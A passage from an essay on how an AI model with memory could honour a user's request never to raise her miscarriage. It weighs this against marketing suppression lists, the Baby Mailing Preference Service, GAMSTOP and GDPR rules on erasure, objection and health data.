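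The assistant could instead keep a list of subjects the user has approved and raise only those. Nora's list might be cooking, running and work. This is a record about her, but it need not contain any trace of the pregnancy. Whether it does depends on how the list was made. A missing subject reveals very little if the list started empty, because nearly everything is missing. But if the list started full and Nora crossed out one entry, the gap reveals about as much as a note would.

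Approved subjects can also lead to barred ones. For example, Nora approves running, and the assistant asks whether she has felt up to it since the spring. To prevent that, either the assistant still has to recognise the barred subject, or the list's entries have to be so narrow that it can hardly volunteer anything. An approved list works best for people who want an assistant that mostly responds to what they bring up.

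### What it takes to recognise the subject

A system can avoid a subject without recognising it. An assistant that never volunteered anything, for example, would never bring up pregnancy. But even a direct answer involves choices. If Nora asks for a film to watch, the assistant has to choose one, and it can't avoid films about losing a baby unless something identifies them.

Recognition requires a general grasp of what pregnancy is and which films are about it, which the model has from training. It also requires the fact that Nora has barred the subject, which the model can't have from training. Only that fact needs a record of her own, and the record may be very small. In FENCE, it could be a single on/off setting.

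Saleh and colleagues used something different, a filter that stores a keyed code computed from the deleted item and checks each proposed memory against it. In their tests it stopped the exact item from returning to memory. It compares exact text, so it would miss the same fact in other words, and it does nothing about copies already in memory. (How much such a code reveals is a separate question.)

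At the other extreme, a system may use the old material to recognise the subject. *Reglos* describes a "silence rule" for requests for help with a task. The agent searches the user's past exchanges for the one that best fits the new request. If that exchange is tied to a request to forget, the agent answers without using any memory. Removing the rule lowered accuracy on the validation questions from 69.6% to 65.9%, so the rule seems to help. But because it relies on searching old conversations, Nora's record would include the messages she may have wanted gone.

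The company running the assistant does not have to hold the record. Nora's phone could store it, check each reply before showing it to her, and check letters before passing them on. Part of this is already feasible, since the FENCE prototype used a local model to detect protected categories, though it still sent the conversation to Google's Gemini for the reply. The argument's conclusion still stands, because a record exists on the phone.

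The phone would have to check the replies itself, because attaching "do not mention pregnancy" to each message would send the provider the record every time. Even then, the provider might work out the subject from the rejected replies if the phone has to ask for new ones. The boundary would also hold only on devices that have the record, so it would fail on a borrowed laptop, and on a new phone until Nora copied the record across.

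### Which requests need a record about the user

Whether a request needs a record about Nora depends on which of the four things she meant, and for how long.

| Request | Does it need a lasting record about Nora? |
|---|---|
| Delete what you hold | No. The job is over once the last copy is gone, though the software may need a temporary list of what to remove. |
| Do not mention it in this chat | No. The chat already contains the instruction. |
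| Never mention it | Yes, unless a rule for all users covers the subject or the assistant raises only subjects she has approved. |
| Never let it shape your answers | Yes, unless the system has erased the information and no source can supply it again, or the system keeps such matters out of everyone's answers. |
| Do not learn it again | Yes, unless the assistant saves nothing, or saves nothing of that kind for anyone. |

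Nora's assistant has a memory and can read her mail, and she said "never". If she wants to keep both features, honoring her request requires a record unless the provider's general rules already cover it. A general rule could handle pregnancy and miscarriage, so the record would need only the details that no rule could anticipate, such as the name Iris and a date in October.

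## Marketing suppression lists and the law that allows them

Marketing firms face a simpler version of Nora's problem whenever someone tells them to stop writing. Many keep the person's address on a suppression list, a list of people who have told the firm not to send them advertising or not to use their details for it. European law gives people a right to stop marketing and a right to have their data erased. A firm with a suppression list keeps some of a person's data from being erased so that it can respect their right to stop marketing.

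### What happens when a firm buys new addresses

Suppose that Nora signed up for emails from a shop selling baby goods in March and unsubscribed in May.

1. The shop takes her address off its mailing file and puts it on its suppression list. If it has no other use for her name, due date and browsing history, it deletes them.
2. In September it buys 20,000 addresses of expectant parents from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal details. Nora's address is among them because she once filled in a form at a maternity clothes shop.
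3. The shop's software puts the new addresses into a standard form, for example by removing capitals and stray spaces, and compares each one with the suppression list.
4. It drops every address that matches, including Nora's, and adds the rest to the mailing file.
5. Her entry stays on the suppression list for the next purchase.

If $C$ is the set of addresses the shop already mails, $B$ the set it has bought and $S$ its suppression list, the addresses it may mail are

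$$M = (C \cup B) \setminus S.$$

Nora left $C$ when she unsubscribed, but she could not leave $B$ because the shop had not bought it yet. If the shop had deleted her address everywhere in May, she would not be in $S$ either, and she would be back in $M$ in September.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the United Kingdom, gives a similar example about phone calls in its guidance on direct marketing. A company calls someone whose number is not on the Telephone Preference Service, a national register of people who don't want sales calls. The person asks the company not to call again, and the company deletes the number. A few months later, it buys a list of numbers that have already been checked against the register. The list includes this person's number because they never registered. With no suppression list to show that the person had objected,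 the company calls again and breaks the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), the British rules on marketing by phone, text and email.

The Committee of Advertising Practice writes the British code for non-broadcast advertising. Rule 10.10 of the code requires marketers to hold limited information, for suppression only, in case they get a person's details again from a third party. They must also check their databases against the relevant suppression files before use and "within a suitable period". A check made only on the day a marketer buys a list would miss anyone who objected between then and the mailing.

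The comparison is literal, so it takes little work and is fairly reliable, but it can miss people who use more than one address. If Nora gave the maternity shop her work email address, the baby shop won't recognise her. The baby shop would catch more of these cases if it also kept her name and postcode, but then it would hold more about someone who had asked it to leave her alone. The trade-off is different for letters, because a street address without a name would also block post to whoever moves in after her.

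### The right to object and the right to erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers objections in Article 21 and erasure in Article 17. The UK kept its own version after leaving the European Union.

Article 21(2) gives people the right to object "at any time" to the use of their personal data for direct marketing, including related profiling. Under Article 21(3), a firm that receives such an objection must stop processing the data for that purpose and has no grounds to refuse. With other objections, under Article 21(1), it can sometimes continue if it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests.

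Under Article 17(1)(c), a person who objects to marketing under Article 21(2) can have their data erased "without undue delay". If they object under Article 21(1) instead, they can have it erased only if the firm has no overriding legitimate grounds for keeping it.

Article 17(3) lists the exceptions, none of which mentions suppression lists. They apply only as far as the processing is necessary for the stated purpose.

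| Exception in Article 17(3) | Could it cover a suppression list? |
|---|---|
| (a) Freedom of expression and information | No. The list publishes nothing. |
| (b) A legal obligation that requires the processing, or a task in the public interest or under official authority | Possibly, if the firm cannot obey the objection without a list. |
| (c) Public health | No. |
| (d) Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics | No. |
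| (e) Legal claims | In part. The firm may need proof that it received and obeyed the objection, but only while someone could still bring a claim. |

Any personal data a firm keeps must also satisfy Article 5. Under the data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c), the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Article 5(1)(b) restricts new uses of data collected for another purpose, and Article 5(1)(e) restricts how long the firm may keep data in a form that identifies people.

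In its guide to erasure, the ICO explains that an erasure request covers only the data an organisation holds when the request arrives, not data that may be created later. An objection to marketing applies from then on. In Nora's terms, Article 17 corresponds to "delete what you hold", while Article 21(2) is closer to "never mention it". Someone who only asks a shop to delete their details has not clearly said what it should do if it buys their address next year.

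### How the UK regulator justifies the list

A firm that receives an objection must stop using the person's details for marketing. The ICO does not regard keeping a suppression list as a marketing use, because the firm keeps the list to comply with the objection. By this reasoning, the objection gives the person no automatic right to have their entry deleted, and the firm does not need an exception to keep it.

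This is too generous on a literal reading of Article 17(1)(c), which gives people a right to the erasure of personal data concerning them, not just data the firm used for marketing. But the literal reading leads to absurd results. If Nora unsubscribed from a shop's newsletter while waiting for a delivery, she could make the shop erase her order, because none of the five exceptions covers the delivery of goods. A workable reading has to allow the firm to keep data it needs for other purposes. The ICO's *Right to object* likewise says that erasure may be inappropriate if the organisation uses the data for other purposes.

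Unlike the delivery, the suppression list became a purpose only because Nora objected. The shop collected her address to advertise to her and now stores it for a new purpose. The new purpose would probably pass the test in Article 5(1)(b), since it is hard to think of one closer to what she wanted. The shop also needs one of the legal bases in Article 6, and the choice affects whether she can get off the list. If the shop relies on its legitimate interests, she can object to the list itself under Article 21(1), giving reasons from her own situation. The shop must then show compelling grounds for keeping her on it. The ICO advises organisations to give such an objection more weight if the processing causes substantial distress. If the shop relies on a legal obligation, Article 21(1) does not apply.

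A legal obligation would also bring in the exception in Article 17(3)(b), but the exception fits awkwardly because it covers obligations that require processing, while Article 21(3) requires the firm to stop. The ICO says that firms should use a suppression list, but that neither data-protection law nor PECR obliges them to have one. A shop that buys addresses every few months may still need a list in practice, because it has no other way to avoid mailing people who objected. A bakery that emails only customers who sign up at the counter could obey an objection by deleting the address. The exception would therefore justify a list for some firms but not for others.

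The purpose argument is the better of the two, but it works only if the firm uses the list for nothing else. The ICO distinguishes suppression lists from screening lists, which firms use to leave out people who don't suit a campaign. Screening is marketing, so people can object to it. Suppose the baby shop learned of Nora's loss from the broker and dropped her because she was unlikely to buy anything. She would get no email, just as if she were on a suppression list, but the shop would be using her miscarriage to improve its advertising.

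### What a firm may keep, and when it must ask again

The ICO describes suppression as keeping "just enough information" about someone to respect their preference in future. The organisation must also mark the information clearly so that nobody uses it for the purposes the person objected to. The ICO put this guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so the details may change.

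A suppression record sometimes needs to hold slightly more than an address. In another of the ICO's examples, a customer receives marketing by text message and by email and replies STOP to a text. The company must stop the texts but may keep sending the emails, because the customer has not unsubscribed from those. It therefore has to record which kind of contact the customer refused, a detail it would not need if the customer had objected to all marketing.

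The ICO gives the example of a customer who objects to marketing and asks the company to delete their information at the same time. The company deletes everything except a small amount of information on its suppression list, and the ICO considers that this complies with the customer's right. The memory agent in *Reglos* similarly responded to a request to forget by adding an entry to a list. The company's entry is easier to defend because the customer made both requests, and the company could not keep honoring the objection to marketing without it. If the customer had asked only for deletion, the company would have to guess whether they cared more about having no record kept or about receiving no marketing.

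A person who has objected to marketing can withdraw the objection or agree to marketing again, and the ICO treats their latest clear indication as the one that counts. Failing to opt out later doesn't override the objection. A company can't contact someone who objected to ask whether they have changed their mind, because that message would itself be marketing. It can add a minor reminder about preferences to a message it is sending anyway, such as an annual statement.

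These rules carry over quite well to assistants. If Nora's assistant asked her every few months whether she still wanted it to avoid her pregnancy, each question would break the boundary. A settings page that she can open when she likes serves the same purpose as the annual statement. The legal argument carries over less well, because Article 21(2) covers only direct marketing, and a remark about baby names in a chat is not ordinarily marketing. A provider that keeps a record of Nora's boundary could not rely on the same absolute duty to stop. It would need another basis, such as her consent. If she withdrew consent, Article 17(1)(b) would entitle her to have the record erased, unless the provider had another legal ground for keeping it.

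### France, Germany and Spain

The French regulator, the CNIL, says in its guidance on managing commercial activities that a firm should keep, for at least three years, the information it needs to respect an objection to marketing. The firm may keep only what it needs, such as an email address, and may use it only to manage the objection. Three years is an odd length because the objection has no expiry date. If a firm deleted the entry after three years and then bought a list with the same address on it, it would start mailing the person again. The period is a minimum, so a firm that still buys addresses has good reason to keep the entry longer.

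In 2025 the CNIL inspected six private companies, all the subject of complaints. Its report, published in the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), lists as a good practice one company's decision to erase all of a person's data after an objection, because it no longer needed any of the data. The CNIL does not say that the objection concerned marketing. Despite the apparent conflict, the practice is consistent with the CNIL's guidance if the company, like the bakery above, had no outside source from which it might get the person's details again.

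In Germany, the data-protection authorities' joint guidance on direct advertising accepts a blocking file, or *Werbesperrdatei*, as the way to make an objection last. Seven German authorities also took part in the 2025 review and received answers from 60 of the 61 organisations they contacted. Some of these organisations confused objecting to a use of data with withdrawing consent to it. The law obliged others to keep some records, such as commercial documents, after an erasure request. The authorities praised them for withdrawing staff access to these records and marking them, so that the records were kept only to meet that obligation. A firm could protect a suppression list in the same way.

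Article 15 of Spain's data-protection law, Organic Law 3/2018, explicitly allows a firm that erases data after a person's objection to marketing to keep the identifying details it needs to prevent future marketing to that person. Article 23 allows shared exclusion systems, which may contain only the data essential for identifying people who don't want advertising. Firms must normally consult these systems before sending direct marketing.

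This settles the question for a Spanish firm more clearly than anything in the GDPR does. It does not quite fill the gap in Article 17(3)(b), because Article 15 permits a firm to keep the details but does not require it to. The law does show that Spain's legislature saw no conflict between a right to erasure and a small record that protects the person who used that right.

### The European review of erasure

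The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, reviewed the right to erasure in 2025 and published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Thirty-two authorities took part and 764 organisations responded, most of which had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The report doesn't discuss marketing suppression lists, but the EDPB promises to clarify how the right to erasure relates to the right to object, which some organisations had asked for.

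More than a dozen authorities told the EDPB of difficulties with the exceptions in Article 17(3), and some organisations treated the exceptions as automatic instead of assessing each case. A firm that put every erasure request straight onto a suppression list, whether or not it ever bought addresses, would be open to the same criticism. The EDPB also found that organisations with a valid reason to refuse erasure did not always protect the data they kept, for example by restricting its use or separating it from other data in their systems.

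An organisation may have good reasons not to edit its backups, because changes can damage the copy it would need after an attack or a failure. In that case, the EDPB expects it to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again, as far as possible, to any system it restores. According to the German authorities in the EDPB national reports, some organisations don't realise that they can only do this if they have documented their deletions.

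So a regulator can want a record even when the person has asked only for erasure. As with Cassandra's tombstones, the danger is that an old copy comes back. But unlike a company with a marketing list, the organisation here controls the source of the old copies, its own backups, and knows when the last one will expire. If it overwrites them every 90 days, it no longer needs the deletion record for this purpose after 90 days. The baby shop has no such date, because brokers may go on selling Nora's address for years.

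### Opt-out records in the United States

American federal law has no general right to erasure, so keeping opt-out records creates fewer legal conflicts. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets firms send commercial email to people who never agreed to it, provided they stop when asked. A sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out. After that, it needs some record of the address, or it might email the person again after buying a mailing list that includes them.

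The Act regulates transfers of the address more closely. Once someone has opted out, neither the sender nor anyone else who knows of the request may sell, lease, exchange or otherwise transfer the address, except to comply with the Act or another law. So the sender can give its list to a company it hires to remove opted-out addresses from a mailing, but it can't sell the list to another advertiser. Without this rule, opting out could increase a person's spam, since clicking "unsubscribe" confirms that somebody reads the mail.

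In the CAN-SPAM Act, Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to report on a national "Do Not Email" registry, which was never created. The FTC advised against it in 2004, partly because it posed the same danger, since spammers could have used it as a directory of working addresses.

The FTC's National Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003. Telemarketers have to check their call lists against a copy no more than 31 days old, which contains phone numbers but no names. A registration doesn't expire, but the FTC removes numbers that have been disconnected and reassigned, so that the previous subscriber's choice doesn't apply to the new one. Some calls are exempt, including those from companies that already do business with the person.

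A person can also tell an individual company not to call again, which overrides the exception for existing customers. Under the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, the company must respect the request and keep a record of it. The rule forbids anyone to sell or use either kind of list except to comply with the rule or to prevent calls to the numbers on it. Since 2024, the company's record has had to include the person's name and number, the seller, the date, and the goods or services offered on the call. These details help the FTC investigate complaints, but the company needs far less to avoid dialling a number. If the call was about a fertility clinic or a debt service, anyone who reads the record can also learn something about why the company called that person.

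California comes closest to Nora's situation because its consumer privacy law includes a right to deletion. Under section 1798.105 of the state's Civil Code, a business that deletes someone's information may keep a confidential record of the request. It may use the record to prevent the sale of that person's information, to comply with laws, or for other purposes that the statute permits. The state's regulations add that a business may keep a record of the request to make sure the information remains deleted. So California expressly allows what Article 17 of the GDPR leaves regulators to infer. (The state also runs a platform that passes a single deletion request to all registered data brokers and uses hashed records to do it.)

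California's deletion right, in Section 1798.105, covers information a business collected from the consumer, so it doesn't clearly cover an address the business bought from someone else. This limit shows why the record is useful. If Nora lived in California and asked the baby shop to delete what she had given it, the shop could keep a note of her request. Whether that note would also keep a purchased copy of her address out of the shop's mailing file would depend on whether she had opted out of its emails too.

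### Conditions the rules share

These laws differ on whether a firm must, may or should keep a record, but the conditions they set are more similar.

| Rules | Contents | Permitted use | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance | Just enough to respect the preference | Complying with the objection | CAP advises firms to keep the record secure |
| French guidance | Only what the firm needs, such as an email address | Managing the objection | General GDPR rules on security |
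| Spanish law | The identifying details needed | Preventing future marketing | General GDPR rules on security |
| CAN-SPAM Act | No specific limit | Transfer only to comply with the law | No sale or other transfer |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Name, number, seller, date and product | Compliance and preventing calls | No sale of the list |
| California section 1798.105 | No specific limit | Preventing sale, legal compliance and other permitted purposes | The record must be confidential |

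The limit on use is the most consistent of the three. The ICO's whole justification depends on it, since a firm that used the list for anything else would no longer have grounds for keeping it. California's wording is the loosest, because "other purposes" could cover a lot.

The requirement to keep suppression records minimal comes mainly from European law. In the United States, the Telemarketing Sales Rule requires more detail than suppression needs, and the CAN-SPAM Act lets the sender decide what to record. An email address is usually enough, though, and reveals little on its own. Knowing whose list it is on can reveal more, especially if the sender sells something related to health, because European law protects health information as special category data. A record of Nora's boundary would normally have to identify the subject itself, so it couldn't be reduced to something as unrevealing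 as an email address.

Restricting access is also easier for the shop than for an assistant. The shop's software compares two columns of addresses and removes the matches. Nobody who writes the emails has to see the suppression list. An assistant that receives "do not mention the pregnancy" in its context can see the record while it writes. Nora's record would be as separate as the shop's only if another program, which could run on her phone, held it and checked the assistant's replies.

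## When being on a list reveals the reason

An instruction to Nora's assistant never to mention her miscarriage reveals the miscarriage, whereas her email address on the baby shop's suppression list reveals little about her. Regulators worked out the rules on marketing lists mainly with addresses in mind, so it is doubtful whether the same permission covers a list of painful subjects. Some existing opt-out lists reveal more than a list of addresses but less than a list of painful subjects.

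### The Baby Mailing Preference Service

In the United Kingdom, Nora could put her name on the Baby Mailing Preference Service (Baby MPS), a free register run by a marketing trade body. It opened in May 2002, according to the Mailing Preference Service's *Frequently asked questions*, for parents who have had a miscarriage or lost a baby in the first weeks of life and don't want baby-related post. The charity Child Bereavement UK lists the service in its directory because such post can cause "unintended hurt" even when the company means well.

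The Mailing Preference Service's *Baby MPS File*, a technical page for companies, lists the details held for each parent who registers: the parent's title, name and postal address, the baby's expected arrival date, and the date of registration. It gives a total of 35,662 records. A company that wants the file signs a licence, pays a yearly fee and downloads it with a password.

Each of these companies would have a line with Nora's name, her address, a due date in October and a registration date in May. Anyone who compared the two dates could guess what had happened, though they couldn't be sure, because parents can also register just to keep advertisers away from a newborn, as Stop Junk Mail points out. But the Data & Marketing Association's *Baby Mailing Preference Service* tells parents that companies checking the register "are advised how your circumstances have changed", so the association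 evidently expects companies to read an entry as news of a loss.

A company can match a name and address without the due date. The date may have other uses, such as telling this pregnancy from a later one or working out when Nora would otherwise start getting offers for toddlers. But a company would learn much less if it could ask only about the parents it was about to write to and got a yes or no for each.

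### Opting out of Mother's Day

Some retailers email their customers before Mother's Day and offer to leave them out of the campaign. To leave someone out, a retailer needs just a yes/no mark beside an address it already holds. Only the retailer and any firm that sends its emails need to check the mark.

The mark also reveals less than an entry in Baby MPS, because people opt out for many reasons. Their mother may have died or stopped speaking to them, they may have lost a child or be unable to have one, or they may be tired of adverts for flowers. Nobody could infer Nora's miscarriage from the list alone. If the retailer had also sold her a maternity dress in April, her opt-out the following March would be stronger evidence of it.

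### Gambling self-exclusion

GAMSTOP is a free service for UK residents who want help controlling their online gambling. They exclude themselves for at least six months, one year or five years, and gambling companies licensed in Great Britain should then refuse them access. GAMSTOP's *Privacy Policy* lists the data it stores: name, date of birth, current address, earlier postcodes, email addresses, mobile numbers and the exclusion itself. GAMSTOP probably needs that much because someone trying to get round the exclusion may use an old address.

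Gambling companies check their customers against GAMSTOP's register without receiving a copy. They send GAMSTOP customers' details as hashed codes, every day and whenever someone tries to log in or sign up, and GAMSTOP tells them whether there is a match. A company therefore learns only about people who use its site or try to. According to Gamstop Betting Shops' *Privacy Policy*, the related scheme for high-street bookmakers passes the person's name and photograph to the companies they have chosen, which alert the relevant shops. More people learn who is on this list because shop staff have to recognise the people on it.

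Being on GAMSTOP's register implies that someone wanted help with gambling. Gambling disorder is a medical diagnosis, but people can register without having it. GAMSTOP's table of special category data covers only health information in correspondence and the material it uses for facial identity checks, not the exclusion itself.

The information also outlasts the exclusion. For seven years after someone ends an exclusion, GAMSTOP tells gambling companies that the person was once excluded, and a company may turn them away. GAMSTOP then archives the data for seven more years, so a five-year exclusion leaves a record for at least 19 years. If Nora's assistant worked like this, it would keep a record of her bar on a subject long after she had lifted it.

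### Article 9 and facts that data reveal indirectly

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, including storing it, unless a condition in Article 9(2) applies. The protected categories include health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. Nora's miscarriage is plainly a matter of health. Cases are harder when the data never state the sensitive fact, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on two such cases.

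Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian executive who had to file a declaration of interests for publication online. Practical Privacy's *Special category edition* explains that the declaration asked for the name of a spouse or partner, which could reveal that he was living with someone of the same sex. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* notes that a partner's name is not sensitive in itself. The CJEU still held that publishing it meant processing special category data, because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it.

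Case C-21/23 arose from a dispute between two German pharmacists. One sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and the other sued because there was no guarantee that customers could first consent to the use of their health data. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, thought the orders were not health data if they allowed only "hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" (Fratini, 2024). After all, people also buy medicines for others in their household.

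The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024) judgment took the broader view that data counts as health data if it can reveal something about a person's health through "collation or deduction", even if the conclusion is only probable. This applies whether the medicine is for the customer or someone else, and even if the conclusion is wrong or the company never wanted to draw it.

That much is settled in the European Union. How it applies to opt-out lists is a matter of inference. An entry in Baby MPS would very likely count as health data, since it makes a loss probable and an innocent explanation does not take it outside the rule. A GAMSTOP exclusion might count too. The Mother's Day mark probably would not by itself, although the CJEU gave no figure for how probable a conclusion must be. (The two registers are British, and CJEU rulings made since the end of 2020 do not bind British courts, which may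 still take them into account.)

Some ordinary marketing lists have the same problem. In 2025 a Norwegian appeal court upheld a fine against Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. According to European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it*, the court confirmed that the fact that someone uses the app is itself special category data. If so, a list of former Grindr users who have refused its marketing would be sensitive even if it held only email addresses.

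The entry "never mention my miscarriage" discloses the miscarriage directly. If an entry only bars the name Iris, the name might belong to a former colleague or a cat that died. But if the list also bars a date in October and a letter from the clinic, a reader could well infer the pregnancy.

### Whether a protective purpose is enough

There is a good case for treating Nora's record like a marketing suppression list. It exists for her benefit and at her request, and it can hold far less than the chats it replaces. The ICO argues that a firm keeps such a list to respect the person's wishes. That argument seems to fit her assistant better than the baby shop, which also has its own reasons to avoid complaints. Refusing the record would be perverse, because people could then bar trivial subjects but not painful ones.

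The ICO's argument explains why a firm may keep an entry despite an erasure request, but Article 9 adds a separate requirement. The CJEU held in *Lindenapotheke* that Article 9's prohibition applies whatever the purpose of the processing. Nora's provider can cite the protective purpose to show that the record is necessary and its contents proportionate, but it still needs to meet a condition in Article 9(2).

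Baby MPS has run for a long time, but that doesn't show that such a list needs no condition for processing special category data. The Mailing Preference Service's *Privacy and Cookies* notice, which covers the register, gives a task in the public interest as the legal basis and mentions no such condition, though the service may still have one. Explicit consent would be easy to obtain, since parents fill in a form whose only purpose is to put them on the list.

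A pending case concerns whether an organisation may keep a sensitive entry after the person has asked for its removal. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its register of baptisms. The diocese struck through his entry but left it legible, which is suppression at best. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) summarises Advocate General Laila Medina's October opinion that he could seek erasure, but that the national court must consider whether the Church has compelling grounds to refuse, such as the correct administration of the sacraments. If the Church has to erase the details, it may keep the date and place of the baptism as long as they no longer identify him.

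The opinion does not bind the CJEU. The Church's possible ground for keeping the entry resembles the argument for a suppression record, because Catholics receive baptism only once and a parish has a reason to know who has already had it. But the diocese wants the entry for its own purposes, whereas Nora's provider would keep hers only because she wanted it to. If she changed her mind, the provider would have no comparable ground for refusing to erase it.

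### The legal basis for Nora's record

Some of the most convenient bases in Article 6 have no counterpart among the conditions in Article 9(2).

| Possible ground | Article 6, for any personal data | Article 9, for health data |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the user | Yes, if avoiding subjects is part of the service | No general counterpart |
| Legitimate interests | Possibly | No counterpart |
| Legal obligation | Doubtful, since the absolute right to object covers only direct marketing | Only in specific fields, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest |
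| Vital interests | Only to protect someone's life or similar interests | Only if the person cannot give consent |
| Consent | Yes | Yes, if it is explicit |

Article 9(2) does not include contract or legitimate interests as general conditions. No court appears to have ruled on an assistant's boundaries, but explicit consent looks like the only condition that would fit Nora's record. A provider that got this wrong might face action from competitors as well as the regulator. The CJEU also held in *Lindenapotheke* that national law may let a competitor sue over a GDPR breach as an unfair commercial practice.

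Keeping the record on Nora's phone might avoid the problem. The GDPR does not apply to what people do with data for purely personal or household purposes, so a note that never leaves the phone could fall outside it. However, the exemption does not cover companies that provide individuals with the means to process data. It is uncertain whether keeping the record on the phone would be enough, and much would depend on whether the provider's software sent anything back.

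### Whether her instruction is explicit consent

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU linked explicit consent to processing whose characteristics and purposes the company has explained accurately, fully and clearly.

When Nora says "Never bring this up again", she makes clear what result she wants but doesn't mention a record. Nobody has told her that the assistant would keep one, how the entry would be worded or who could see it. She may think she has asked for everything to be deleted. Her request is therefore probably not explicit consent to the record, though this is an inference from the general rules.

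Asking for a lasting result doesn't necessarily mean accepting whatever is needed to achieve it. People don't generally know that avoiding a subject can require a record. Even if a user does know, her consent has to concern the processing itself, and an assistant can carry out her wish in several ways, some of which reveal much more than others.

The provider could solve most of this by asking permission. After Nora's message, the assistant could explain that avoiding the subject in future chats means storing a short note, show her the note's wording and purpose, and offer a button to accept or refuse. Showing her the subject again is unkind, but it only happens once. The assistant could hide the wording until she taps it, but then she might agree to something she had not read.

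It would be better to ask this about every boundary, not only sensitive ones. Otherwise the software would first have to classify the subject, and anyone who saw the question on the screen would know that the subject was sensitive.

Nora might also have consented earlier, when she turned memory on. That could be enough if the provider had explained that memory would include health information and a list of subjects to avoid, and she had expressly agreed to both. Accepting general terms of service would not be enough.

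### If she withdraws her consent

Nora may withdraw her consent at any time, and the GDPR requires withdrawing it to be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make the earlier storage unlawful, but the provider can't use the record afterwards. The provider probably has no other ground for keeping a note about her miscarriage, so it must erase the note.

The boundary would then end with the record, unless a general rule for all users covered the subject. The provider ought to explain this before she confirms. It can do so without naming the subject, for example by saying that the assistant may again raise subjects from the deleted list.

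A person cannot cancel a GAMSTOP exclusion before the minimum period ends, so GAMSTOP deliberately relies on its contract with them rather than on consent, which they could withdraw. If a court decided that the exclusion was special category data, the contract would no longer be enough, and GAMSTOP would need something else, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest.

An assistant has less reason than GAMSTOP to lock a boundary in place. People sign up with GAMSTOP to protect themselves from a decision they might make later, whereas Nora wants the assistant to stop bringing up her pregnancy, and she loses nothing by being free to change her mind.

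The provider must also be able to prove that she consented, so it has a reason to keep some evidence even after she withdraws consent. A dated entry that shows she accepted and later cancelled a boundary, but doesn't name the subject, should be enough. Otherwise the proof of consent would become another copy of the record.

It may be hard to tell whether she has withdrawn her consent to the record. Asking about the miscarriage in November, for the doctor's form, does not withdraw it. Saying "Delete everything you know about me" probably does, because the record is part of what the provider knows about her.

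### Subjects that involve other people

Suppose Nora also tells the assistant never to mention her brother's overdose. She can consent to a record about her own health but not to one about his. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU held that it does not matter whether the data reveal the health of the user or of another person, which leaves little room for treating data about his health differently. No condition in Article 9(2) clearly covers a note about him. On a strict reading, the provider could store her instruction about the miscarriage but would have to refuse to store the one about the overdose.

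This difficulty arises less often with marketing lists, because most entries concern only the person who made the request. GAMSTOP sometimes receives other people's details when users register, and it relies on legitimate interests to process them. That basis is enough for a shared phone number, but a relative's medical history would need further legal justification.

The strict reading would affect far more than boundaries. It would also cast doubt on whether an assistant may save a chat in which Nora asks how to support her brother, or whether an email service may store her letter to a friend about him, so a court would have good reason to look for a narrower reading. Of these uses, the boundary probably poses the least risk to him, since it makes the assistant talk about him less. But that argument again appeals to purpose, which the CJEU has ruled out as a way to avoid the prohibition.

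The provider can reduce the problem by leaving the other person out of the record. Shortening "my brother's overdose" to "overdose" removes the reference to Nora's brother, although someone who knows the family might still work it out. The shorter note could also suggest that Nora was the one who overdosed. Under *Lindenapotheke*, that false conclusion about her health would get the same protection as a true one.

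### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's digital laws, known as the Digital Omnibus. A draft would have changed how sensitive data is treated, but the Commission dropped that change from the final version. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data-protection authorities, was "quite relieved" by the decision.

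The final proposal contains a new exception, Article 9(2)(k). European Law Blog explains that it would let special category data remain in AI datasets, systems or models in certain circumstances if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states' governments had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Their text would keep the current definition of personal data and add safeguards to the exception, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. In late November, the European Parliament still had to adopt its position before negotiations could proceed, so Article 9 and the two rulings continue to apply.

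The new exception would probably give a provider little basis for keeping a record of Nora's boundary. The provider would create that record on purpose and could delete it quickly, so it could hardly claim that removal took disproportionate effort. The exception might matter more for the information she wanted gone. If a provider had trained a model on her chats from March, it could argue that any trace of the pregnancy in the model was too difficult to remove.

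## Exact records: keeping the instruction in words

Suppose Nora agrees to let the assistant keep a record of her boundary. The simplest kind is an exact record, which names the subject in words. The software saves the line "Do not mention the pregnancy" and adds it to the context of every later chat, so the model reads it along with whatever she asks. Assistants already insert saved memories this way, so a provider could add the feature with little new software.

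The software has to write the line while the chat in May is still in the context, because "Never bring this up again" is useless in June if there is no record of what "this" was. Some program, probably the model itself, must decide what "this" covers, and it can get this wrong. For example, "the pregnancy" is too narrow if Nora also meant the name Iris, and "babies" is too broad if she is looking forward to a niece.

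Because the line is in words, she can spot the mistake and fix it. She might change the line to "Do not mention my pregnancy, the due date or the name Iris unless I ask." The new line covers the name Iris, which no general list of sensitive subjects would contain, and includes the exception she needs for the doctor's form in November. Anyone else who opens the same settings page can also read the line.

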